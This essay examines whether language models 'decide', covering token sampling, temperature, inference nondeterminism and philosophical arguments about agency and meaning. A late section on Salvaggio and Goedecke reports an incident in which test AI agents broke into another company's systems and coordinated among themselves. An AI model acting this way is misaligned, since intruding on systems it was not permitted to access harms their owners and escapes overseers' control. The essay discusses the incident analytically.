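# Does a language model decide? Choice, chance and explanation in stochastic systems

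## How a language model produces a word, and where chance comes in

When a chatbot turns down a request, people often say that the model decided to refuse. Others answer that the program drew its words at random, and so it no more decided to refuse than a die decides how to land.

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its makers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until it predicts well what comes next in a passage. Further training turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. To produce each piece of text, the program computes probabilities for the possible next pieces, and a random draw usually selects one. Both sides of the dispute can accept this description, but they disagree about whether any part of it should be called deciding. It is hard to judge who is right without knowing exactly where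 chance comes in.

### One step of generation

Language models process text in units called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Each step of generation takes all the text so far and adds one new token.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, take the step apart. The network converts the text so far into a long list of numbers. For every token in the vocabulary it also holds a second list of the same length, which training has fixed. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, adds a constant, and the total is that token's score, or logit. Scores can be negative, and they do not sum to anything in particular. To get probabilities the program applies the softmax formula (which economists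 also use, to model human choice):

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the result. The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The list of tokens with their probabilities is called the distribution.

Suppose someone has made a borderline request and the reply so far is "I". Suppose also, unrealistically, that the vocabulary has only three tokens: "can't" with a score of 2, "can" with 1 and "might" with 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities. Laid end to end, the probabilities fill a line from 0 to 1, with each token covering a stretch equal to its probability.

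| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Stretch of the line | Probability at T = 0.5 | Stretch of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| can't | 2 | 0.665 | 0 to 0.665 | 0.867 | 0 to 0.867 |
| can | 1 | 0.245 | 0.665 to 0.910 | 0.117 | 0.867 to 0.984 |
| might | 0 | 0.090 | 0.910 to 1 | 0.016 | 0.984 to 1 |

The sampler, the part of the program that makes the draw, receives a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose stretch contains it. If the number is 0.70, it lands on "can" at temperature 1, and the model will probably go on to comply. At temperature 0.5 the same number lands on "can't", and the model will probably refuse. The text, the scores and the random number are the same in both cases, and only the temperature, which an engineer set, is different.

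At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software treats this case separately and takes the top-scoring token. This involves no random draw, so the reply begins "I can't" every time.

Many systems also trim the distribution before drawing from it, as *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Trimming can change the answer even when it removes only a token that the draw had not selected. With top-p at 0.9, "might" drops out of the example and the other two probabilities grow to 0.731 and 0.269. The number 0.70 now selects "can't" even at temperature 1, which changes the answer from yes to no.

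The new token is then added to the text, and the step repeats on the longer text. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible continuations of twenty tokens. A different draw early on can change the rest of the continuation.

Almost any sampled answer of some length contains words that the network did not score highest. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) shows this with a short calculation. If the top token has a probability of 0.45 at every step, the chance of drawing it $n$ times in a row is $0.45^n$, which is about 1 in 2,900 for ten tokens and 1 in 8.6 million for twenty. Real distributions are often far more lopsided, but even at 0.99 a step, fewer than one answer in a hundred would stay on the top token for 500 tokens.

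All this chance comes from the draw. The network computes scores from the text by ordinary arithmetic, with no random step, and researchers can stop before the draw. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does this to study moral judgement. The model has to answer each dilemma with "1" or "2", and the researchers read the probabilities of the two tokens without sampling either. With the settings held constant, the same prompt then gives the same probabilities on every trial. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) defines a language model as a distribution paired with a sampling function, with the random number supplied from outside. Once that number is given, the sampling function also has only one possible output.

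So it would be wrong to picture the network as trying out random lines of thought. Hydari and Iqbal warn against this, even for "reasoning" models, which generate a long stretch of working before they answer. That working is a string of tokens, normally sampled like any others, so the difference is that more draws come before the answer. A model that replies with a single token makes one draw, while a model that first writes a page of working makes hundreds, any of which may change the result.

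### Where the random numbers come from

Computers usually make the draw with a pseudo-random generator rather than physical randomness. The generator is a fixed procedure that produces numbers with no visible pattern. It starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence.

A sampled text can therefore be repeated exactly. Hydari and Iqbal consider two copies of a model with the same text and the same seed. Both copies compute the same distribution and their generators supply the same number, so they select the same token. They then have the same longer text, and both generators have advanced by one, so the next token also matches, as does every token after it. The tutorial includes code to test this with two copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The copies sample forty tokens at temperature 0.8 and should produce the same forty.

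Commercial services don't guarantee that the same settings will give the same output. OpenAI describes outputs from a fixed seed as "mostly deterministic", and Microsoft warns that some variation is still common when the seed and all other settings are unchanged. Users also can't always turn off the random draw. According to AWS's page *Claude Fable 5*, that model, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, accepts only a temperature of 1.0.

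Answers vary even at temperature zero, where no word is drawn at random. Part of the cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. A computer that adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$ gets 0, but if it subtracts $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. According to a common explanation, the order varies because graphics chips run many sums in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order. Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues rely on this explanation in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*.

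Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab showed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that the scores for the same request vary mainly because batch size varies. They ran the same matrix multiplication on a graphics chip a thousand times and got the same result to the last digit each time. But a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums, which changes the rounding and therefore the last digits of the scores. If two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to swap them.

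In their experiment, the researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the chip routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, and all thousand answers were identical. The fix slows the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 with an improved version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced the same month that SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, now offered deterministic operation based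 on this work. A change of chip or software version can still alter the computed numbers.

Karelin and colleagues suggest that this noise, by keeping computation from repeating itself exactly, might provide a basis for "agentive" AI, closer to living things than to calculators. But they also say that if someone can remove the randomness without affecting the system's behaviour, it was doing no constructive work. Thinking Machines Lab removed it, and the model still answered the question about Feynman. That is only one model and one prompt, so it doesn't settle the question, but it does make the rounding noise look like a side effect of busy servers.

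### Three things "random" can mean

A good deal of the dispute runs on the word "random", which covers at least three different ideas.

An event is random in the physical sense if the state of the world beforehand leaves its outcome open. Radioactive decay is the standard example, on the usual reading of quantum physics. "Random" can also mean unpredictable, which depends on what someone knows. The next card in a shuffled deck is random to the players even though the order of the deck is already fixed. People also call a selection random when nothing about the selected option gave a reason to select it.

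When a language model draws a token using a seeded generator, the weights, the text, the settings and the seed allow only one result. The draw is unpredictable to a user who lacks the seed, but it is not physical chance. The same is largely true of coins and dice. As Simmons points out, physics determines how a coin lands once it has left the hand, and the result seems random only because people toss coins in ways that hide which side will come up. The claim that "a die does not decide" is reasonable if it means that the die has no control over the outcome, but not if it means that the outcome was physically open, because that is true of neither the die nor the seeded draw.

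The phrase "for no reason" needs qualifying. The number 0.70 in the worked example did not depend on the request, so it gave no reason for "can" over "can't". But the probabilities, 0.665 and 0.245, would have been different for a different request.

"Random" can mean that the options are equally well supported or that the outcome is unpredictable, and it is easy to confuse the two. *Decision-Time for the Donkey* points out that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher does this in his work on choice between equal options, the problem of Buridan's ass, which starves between two identical meals. Rescher defines a random choice as one where the evidence for each option has equal weight, but he also asks for empirical checks on the randomness of the selecting device. A shopper who always takes the left-hand one of two identical tins has no reason to prefer it but is completely predictable. A sampler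 facing options with probabilities of 0.665 and 0.245 is unpredictable, although the options are far from equal.

Alan Turing wrote about a version of the dispute in 1950. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that proposed the imitation game, describes a "digital computer with a random element", which can be instructed to throw a die, or use some electronic equivalent, and store the resulting number. Turing notes that people sometimes said such a machine had free will, but writes "I would not use this phrase myself", without giving a reason. He adds that observers cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine that based its choices on the digits of π would behave in much the same way.

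The digits of π are fixed but look patternless, so Turing's second machine closely resembles a modern sampler with a seed. His remark applies to chatbots too. If two chatbots have identical weights, but one takes its random numbers from a radioactive source and the other from a seeded generator, readers of their answers could not normally tell which is which. So when people say that a chatbot decided something, they cannot be responding to the presence of physical chance inside it.

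### What "decide" can mean

In its weak sense, to decide is just to fix an outcome, as a coin toss decides who kicks off. Jon Elster, in the Tanner Lectures, mentions a divorcing couple who let a coin decide custody of the children. Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, describes this sort of procedure as an agent delegating the final selection to a random device. Elster notices that somebody must first settle which option goes with heads and which with tails, and that an endless series of lotteries cannot settle this. The same holds for a sampler. In the example, "can't" came first on the line and "might" last. If the order were reversed, every probability would stay the same, but 0.70 would select "can't". The arbitrary ordering of the vocabulary therefore helped to fix whether this reply was a refusal.

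In the middle sense, which is more demanding, to decide is to select among represented options by a process that evaluates them. A chess program decides in this sense if it lists the legal moves, rates the position after each and plays the best one. A coin does not, because nothing in it represents custody or evaluates it.

In the strong sense, to decide is to commit oneself for reasons and be answerable for it, as a judge does, or someone who makes a promise. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, means this kind of agency when he ties moral responsibility to the capacity to take one's actions as one's own. *The Act of Choice* makes a less demanding point about people, that choosing is itself something a person does, and that people need to do it because they often cannot judge which option is best.

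Distinguishing the senses of "decide" resolves part of the disagreement. A die decides things in the weak sense, and so, trivially, does any sampler. It is still open whether computing a score for "can't" amounts to evaluating it, and whether anything in the system could be committed to the answer.

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser draw a related distinction in "Picking and Choosing" (*Social Research*, 1977). People choose when what they take is "determined by the differences in one's preferences" over the alternatives, a definition Sunstein quotes from them in *Picking vs. Choosing*. When there are no such differences, they can only pick. Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, gives the example of a bowl of identical candies from which you may take one. You would rather have one than none, but you have no reason to take this one rather than that. She adds that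 picking need not be trivial, since reasons can also balance when the stakes are high. *The Concept of Picking* also separates picking from tossing a coin. Someone who picks relies on a causal process in themselves that has nothing to do with reasons, whereas someone who tosses a coin leaves the matter to a formal lottery.

When "big" and "large" have nearly equal probabilities and would do equally well, a language model's draw resembles picking. When one token has a probability of 0.999, the draw looks more like choosing, if the scores reflect anything like reasons. The example with 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 fits neither description, because the options are clearly ranked but a lower-ranked one can still be drawn. Much of the discomfort about saying that a model "decided" comes from cases like this.

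### What "the model" refers to

The subject of the sentence is as slippery as the verb. "The model" may refer to any of four things.

- **The trained network.** It computes scores and probabilities, and apart from rounding it gives the same ones for the same text. It contains no draw, and it never produces a word on its own. In the example it gave odds for complying and odds for refusing.
- **The network with its sampler.** This combination does produce words, and chance belongs to it.
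- **The character.** A chatbot's text presents an assistant who speaks as "I", and a reader who says that "it" refused may mean that assistant, much as one talks about a figure in a novel.
- **An agent acting over many steps.** Here a further program turns the model's output into actions, such as searching a database or editing a file, and feeds the results back as new text.

With an agent, a draw can have effects outside the conversation. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support system handling a refund request. The invented probabilities for its next move are 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for passing the case to a human, 0.142 for asking a question and 0.019 for denying the request. About one run in fifty would deny the request at that step, even though the text and the scores are the same in every run. Reusing the seed would reproduce that draw as long as nothing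 else had changed. But an agent also reads live databases and web pages, which can change between runs, so it may act differently even with the same random numbers.

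## The view that sampling is not choosing

In the refund example, about one run in fifty turns the customer down, and that run differs from the others only in a random number. A natural conclusion is that nothing in the system chose to refuse. Keshet, an engineer at the Technion, goes further and argues that language models never choose anything in the sense that would make them open to praise or blame.

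### Commitment and the thermometer

Keshet's argument has five steps:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to things can bear moral responsibility.
2. Commitment takes "intrinsic intentionality" and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. Acting in this way is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have neither capacity, so they lack free will of this kind.
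5. Language models therefore cannot bear moral responsibility.

To support the first step, Keshet compares someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Unlike the seizure, the deception expresses a commitment, though a bad one, and people can blame the deceiver for it.

Intentionality, in the second step, is the philosophers' word for aboutness. Someone who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" has a thought about a dog. The thought means something to the person who has it, and if there is no dog, that person is mistaken. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer that displays 22°C also seems to be about something, but its intentionality is derived, because it depends on people having built it and read it that way. If the room is at 18°C, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. A promise is the clearest example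 of the other half of the second step. A person who means to keep a promise knows what would count as keeping it, and can later admit to breaking it.

The argument depends most on its fourth step. A model learns which tokens tend to follow which, and Keshet sees nothing in that task that connects the tokens with the world outside the text. This builds on John Searle's argument that following rules for handling symbols does not amount to understanding them, and on Stevan Harnad's that symbols need some grounding in things other than symbols. A chatbot's sentence about a dog would then be like the thermometer's reading of 22°C, in that readers supply what it is about. Keshet says the same of reasoning models, which may write out several solutions and keep the most frequent one. In Keshet's view, they do not recognise the solutions as competing reasons or endorse the one they keep.

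This argument moves rather quickly from what training rewards to what happens inside the model. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares this to saying that people only ever think about reproduction because evolution selected them for it, when someone doing a sum is thinking about the sum. He cites Anthropic researchers' finding that Claude predicts line breaks by tracking its position in the line along a spiral in a six-dimensional space, which is very different from looking up which token usually comes next. The finding doesn't show that the position means anything *to* Claude, so Keshet's conclusion could still be right, but the training task alone cannot establish it.

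Keshet's appendix answers four objections. The first comes from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs when doing so predicts its behaviour well. Keshet replies that predictive success does not make the beliefs meaningful to the system. Another comes from functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, so a machine with the right organisation would have one. Keshet replies that matching inputs and outputs proves nothing about meaning. But functionalism is about what happens between input and output, and Keshet asserts without argument that the right organisation there is not enough.

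Compatibilists say that an action can be free even if earlier events fully caused it, provided the causes include responsiveness to reasons. Keshet accepts this but says that models respond to statistical correlations rather than reasons. The last objection is that chatbots produce good moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and defend breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. The claim that it has no such capacity seems too strong, since a user can paste both passages into one conversation and ask which one stands, and the chatbot can withdraw the other. Still, the next user's conversation normally starts without that correction, so it is hard to say who would be bound by it.

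### How much depends on the draw

None of the five steps mentions random numbers. Keshet does discuss them, because different answers to the same prompt can look like free choice, and says that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". Suppose an operator sets the temperature to zero, so that the borderline request gets "I can't" every time. The weights and training have not changed, so if the model's words had only derived meaning at temperature 1, they have only derived meaning now. Keshet also counts taking the top token as a sampling method, and says that free will does not depend on indeterminism.

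Keshet's case against agency in models barely depends on sampling, despite the paper's title. The point about sampling rebuts one argument for agency, that a model must be choosing because its answers vary. But a random draw can't show that agency is missing either, since friends who roll a die to settle who cooks can still be committed to the result.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give random selection a bigger role. If they are right, "I can't help with that" means nothing when a chatbot produces it, so the chatbot has not refused anything and therefore has not decided to refuse.

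They start with a speaker, Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window." Whether she has mentioned an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on her intention. Suppose she thinks it is the animal, and everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners will take her to mean the cricket bat, but most people would still judge that what she said was false. The intention need not be conscious. It is enough that her thought about the animal explains why she said the words.

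Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have no such thoughts, and the random draw is one of their reasons. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she can word her answer in many ways, but all of them give the same directions. The tokens a model draws from need not lead to the same answer. At any temperature above zero, the model may give contradictory answers to the same question, and nothing in the context explains the difference.

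This is a better use of randomness than Keshet's. If an intention is a thought that explains the words, and a random number explains why "can" appeared instead of "can't", it is hard to see what thought could be the intention behind "can". But the argument applies only when the probability is split between conflicting answers. When the draw is between "big" and "large", the model, like Sita, has several wordings for one message. At temperature zero the problem disappears because there is no random draw, so the argument has to rest on its other claims. A weak one is Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. That is true when the word enters the network, but each layer then mixes in information from the surrounding words, so the numbers differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket.

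Some also dispute whether words need a speaker's intention at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an objection from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in which a student, Lucy, reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic (it was Gödel) and repeats it. She has referred to Peano, although everything she believes about him is false, because the name already had a history of use. A model's words have such a history too. The reply is that Lucy at least intends to use the name as others do. If she instead gave the name to a pet aardvark, it would refer to the aardvark.

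Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why chatbots seem to make sense by imagining an ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell out a sentence about bats. Readers see a meaning that nobody put there. The comparison is flawed because the ant's sentence is a fluke, whereas a chatbot asked whether any mammals can fly will produce a sentence about bats again and again. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that people can learn from it.

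### The likeliest action and the best one

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues, without relying on a theory of meaning, that a next-word predictor cannot imitate an agent that takes the action it expects to be best. Asked what it would do, the predictor instead gives the answer most likely to follow the question. Goldstein argues that a clever trader could make money from this difference.

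Suppose a model's answers about three options reflect uncertainty over how to rank them. The table uses Goldstein's probabilities and shows which rankings support each answer.

| Ranking, best first | Probability | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.2 | | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | | | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

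Every ranking in the table is sensible, but the totals form a cycle. The same thing happens in elections, where one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

Suppose the model holds A and the trader charges $1 per swap. The trader first offers C for A. The model gives C a probability of 0.6 and A 0.4, so at temperature zero it pays for the swap. It then pays to swap C for B, and B for A. The model now holds A again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which economists call a money pump.

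An agent that weighed the options would put a value on each. It could, for example, give 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, and average over the rankings. A then scores 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2. B and C also score 2, so this agent would pay nothing to swap one for another. Different points could break the tie, but no set of values puts A above B, B above C and C above A.

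With random draws, the model accepts each offer in the circle with a probability of 0.6, so the trader needs five offers on average to complete the circle and loses nothing when the model refuses. The trader no longer even needs the circle, because a model offered only A and B will eventually pay for B, which it does four times in ten, and then pay to get A back.

Goldstein has a similar argument about bets. Suppose events A and B can't both happen, and a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the view that their chances are 30% and 40%, 0.3 to 10% and 20%, and 0.3 to 20% and 10%. Its most likely answer is 30% for A and 40% for B. For "A or B" it is also 30%, because the last two views agree on that total. If the model buys bets that pay $100 on A and on B at those prices, and sells one on "A or B", it loses $40 whatever happens. A person who averaged the three views would say 21%, 25% and 46%,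 and the first two add up to the third.

Incoherence of this kind occurs in practice. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar 2026) asked models for forecasts about events built from stock returns and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. It found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) reports that Chadwick and colleagues had already constructed money pumps and losing sets of bets against language models.

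Goldstein's trader needs to make each offer in a fresh conversation, because within one conversation the model can read its earlier answers and stick to them. Goldstein therefore allows that a coherent agent might exist for the length of a conversation, even if the underlying model is not one.

### What training by reward changes

Goldstein dismisses reward training as irrelevant in a footnote. The money pump works on any model whose odds are circular, however they became so. But the explanation of why the odds would be circular depends on the contrast between the most likely answer and the best one, and reward training blurs that contrast.

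After learning to predict text, most chatbots go through a stage in which they produce answers, a scoring system rates the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes a model as a policy whose actions are tokens and whose training maximises expected reward. The model samples its answers in this stage, so Keshet's statement that training does not use sampling holds only for the earlier text-prediction stage.

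Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original text predictor. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the distribution that such training aims at:

$$p(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $p_0(x)$ is the text predictor's probability for answer $x$, $r(x)$ is the reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that naming A earns a reward of 2, B 1 and C 0. The text predictor's odds of 1.5 to 1 for A over B grow by a factor of $e$ to about 4.1 to 1, a probability of 0.80. The probability of B over C also rises to 0.80. C's odds against A shrink from 1.5 to about 0.2, which removes the circle because the model now names A rather than C with a probability of 0.83. With the options in this order, removing the circle requires A's reward to exceed C's by more than about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 1.5.

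The rewards cannot rank answers in a circle, because each answer gets a single number. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) makes this point as a criticism. If human raters as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward model can represent their preferences. But the same point supports Goldstein's argument. After reward training, the probability of an answer depends partly on how well answers like it scored, not only on how often people write them. However, the formula describes an ideal that real training may not reach, and the training may not carry over to choices it never covered.

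Sampling would still let the trained model take B over A one time in five, and a patient trader could profit from that. But Goldstein accepts that a creature might have beliefs and desires if it mostly did what was best and sometimes made random mistakes. Goldstein says models are different because they just follow their token probabilities. If those probabilities rise with value, however, a model that follows them also mostly does what is best and sometimes makes random mistakes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats token scores as values, so lower temperatures concentrate probability on the best option. Goldstein leaves this possibility open in another footnote.

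Experimental results on how often models have circular preferences vary a good deal. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that the chance of a cycle among three outcomes fell sharply as models grew, to below 1% in the largest it tested. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms and the victims of a runaway car. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around one ranking could not explain the inconsistencies, even with the wording and order held fixed. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better, much as in Goldstein's table, although a single ranking was enough for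 Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* comes closest to a direct test, because it measured the odds of each answer without sampling. In 36 of 60 sets of dilemmas, a single ranking matched the favoured answer on every pair. In the other 24, a model at temperature zero would have shown circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. GPT-5.2 avoided such circles in 10 of its 12 sets. Goldstein's argument assumes that the odds come from a mixture of rankings, but only 13 of the 60 sets had odds that any such mixture could produce. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models that reason before answering comply better with the standard axioms of rational choice, one of which rules out circular preferences.

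Goldstein has found a real weakness, but "never" is too strong. How exploitable a model is depends on its training and on whether it reasons before answering, and the architecture does not determine it.

### From dice to pinball

People who reject talk of machine decisions can now draw on a comparison other than dice. *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio's August 2026 essay in Cybernetic Forests, discusses an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In response to headlines about "rogue AI", Salvaggio argues that nobody typed an order to attack, but that engineers who design such systems are building "a pinball machine for words". In his comparison, language is the steel ball, and the levers knock it about in ways the engineers ought to foresee.

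In reward training, engineers pose questions with checkable answers and reward the words that tend to lead there, which Salvaggio likens to a game of capture-the-flag played with text. The system then keeps writing in the ways that used to reach a flag, even when there isn't one. The 1,200 agents that exchanged notes during the incident were mostly one model running many times over, which Salvaggio calls a "stochastic flock". On this view, the responsibility belongs to the people who removed the safeguards and let the test run unwatched.

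Pinball is a better comparison for a language model than dice. The ball's path depends on the table's layout, which somebody designed, and on what the ball has already hit. Pinball also needs no random numbers, so the comparison fits a model at temperature zero equally well. But each word of a request can change what a model is likely to write, while a pinball table stays the same whatever anyone says to it.

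| | A fair die | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the odds | Its shape and the throw | The trained weights and all the text so far |
| What people say to it | Makes no difference | Changes the odds |
| A good reason for one option | Makes no difference | Can shift the odds sharply |
| An irrelevant detail | Makes no difference | Can shift the odds too |
| Earlier results | Do not affect the next throw | Become part of the text and change later odds |
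| Rewards for good results | Have no effect | Change the weights during training |
| If there is no random draw | Nothing selects an option | The top-scoring token wins |

Tak and colleagues provide evidence that a model's choices can respond to reasons. They had Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before it answers, choose between a sure sum and a gamble, and they varied the amounts and the chances. The model switched abruptly to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure sum. This differs from the bias of a loaded die, which favours the same face whatever the stakes.

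The odds also respond to things that are not reasons. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, swapping the order of two options changed the ranking, or the circular preferences that ruled out a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Order and framing affect people too, so this alone would not disqualify the model as a chooser. Fear is a less clear case. When Tak and colleagues prompted the model to be afraid, it almost stopped gambling, even on very good terms. But in a sample of its reasoning that they print, the model calculates that it should gamble, then declines because the user wants it to show fear. That looks more like following an instruction than being swayed by a mood.

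A defender of Keshet can accept every row of the table. A spam filter responds to a message's content, and its makers adjust it when it gets things wrong, but nobody thinks it stands by its verdicts. Connecting a model to tools doesn't obviously change this. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that predicting tokens can then amount to a policy for acting, as it does in the refund system. But if that system wrongly denies a claim, the customer will want the company to apologize and pay.

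The reply is a good argument against calling a model's output a decision in the strong sense, which requires someone to be answerable for it. It is weaker against the middle sense, because we can say that a chess program selected a move without showing that it was committed to winning.

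## The view that "decides" is right when it predicts

Daniel Dennett also used a chess program as his main example in 1971, when he argued that people can ascribe goals to a machine without first settling whether it has a mind. In his view, the ascription only has to help them predict what the machine will do. On this view, anyone can test the claim that a model decided to refuse by checking whether it helps predict what the model does next.

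### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three stances for predicting what a chess-playing computer will do. From the physical stance, you work it out from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. That would be far too much work for a game of chess, but it is the only stance from which you can predict a breakdown, such as the machine doing nothing because it isn't plugged in. From the design stance, you rely on what the parts are for. As long as nothing malfunctions, you can work out the next move by following the program's instructions, without knowing what the chips are made of.

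The best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. Dennett says an opponent could predict better by asking which move would be most rational, given the computer's goals, the rules of chess and the information it had. This approach, the intentional stance, assumes that the program is in working order and also well designed, so its predictions fail wherever the program has a weakness.

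The choice of stance is practical. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against a chess computer, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing the machine. A player can refuse to take the intentional stance, but Dennett expects that player to lose. He does not claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires, and says that calling them "belief-analogues" would leave every prediction the same.

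Dennett adds that the stance works whether or not the machine's operations are determinate, so a random draw is not in itself an objection. It matters only if it makes behaviour hard to predict from goals.

### A die, a chess program and an agent

Suppose someone says that a die wants to land on six. If the die could influence how it lands, six would come up more often than the other numbers, and it doesn't. They could reply that the die wants a six but has no influence over how it lands. We would then expect a six on one throw in six, which we could already work out from the die's shape.

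Attributing goals to a chess program or a language-model agent is more useful, because it lets us predict what the system will do in situations nobody has seen yet. The table compares these systems, using the refund system from earlier as the agent.

| | A die | A chess program | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed goal | To land on six | To win | To handle claims properly |
| New situation | Someone offers a prize for a six | The opponent attacks its queen | The order database returns an error |
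| Prediction from the goal | More sixes (false) | It will save the queen or get something better in return | It will try again, ask the customer or call a human |
| Prediction without the goal | One six in six | Very little, unless you run the program | Very little, unless you run the model |

The intentional stance predicts roughly what an agent will do, but rarely its exact words. Someone who knew only the refund agent's goal would expect it to look up the order, ask a question or pass the case to a human. They would be right in 98% of runs, but would not foresee the denial in the other 2%. So "it decided to look up the order" is a useful explanation by Dennett's standard, but "it decided to deny the refund" is a poor one, because it suggests an aim that the other runs don't support.

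Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, supports the predictive view with the example of the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Some agents persuaded others to sacrifice themselves for the group. Some worked on tasks that brought them no immediate benefit, some planned while others carried out the plans, and a few argued or refused to cooperate. Goedecke says that people who regard models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together by statistics, need a new theory for each of these behaviours. So does anyone who thinks of models as Salvaggio's steel balls. Describing the agents as "broadly human-like" accounts for all of the behaviours. Similarly, saying that the chess program Stockfish is trying to protect its king is more helpful than saying that it is multiplying numbers, and people say that Amazon "wants" something without supposing that the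 company has feelings.

Most of this explains the incident after it happened, which is easier than predicting it, although Goedecke says a 2009 forum post arguably anticipated self-sacrificing agents. The argument also goes beyond Dennett's. The intentional stance assumes only that a system acts sensibly given its goals and information, which gives no reason to expect arguments among colleagues. You would expect those from a system trained on human writing. In a footnote, Goedecke says that anyone who reasons this way has already joined the human-like side. That seems too quick, because predicting a system's behaviour from how engineers trained it is the design stance, which doesn't assume that the system wants anything.

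### From useful talk to real minds

Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion from successful prediction than Dennett did in 1971. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, contrast this view with the idea that models, like printing presses, only pass on what people have written.

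Lederman and Mahowald defend the printing-press idea up to a point, since even new sentences can inherit their meaning from human text. But the idea runs into difficulty when a model refers to something new. Suppose a user describes a newly discovered beetle and asks a chatbot to name it, and the chatbot uses the name correctly for the rest of the conversation. Unlike Lucy's "Peano", this name has no history of use. An intention to name the beetle would easily explain the chatbot's words. They offer this as a solution open to interpretationists, without claiming that models are conscious or intelligent.

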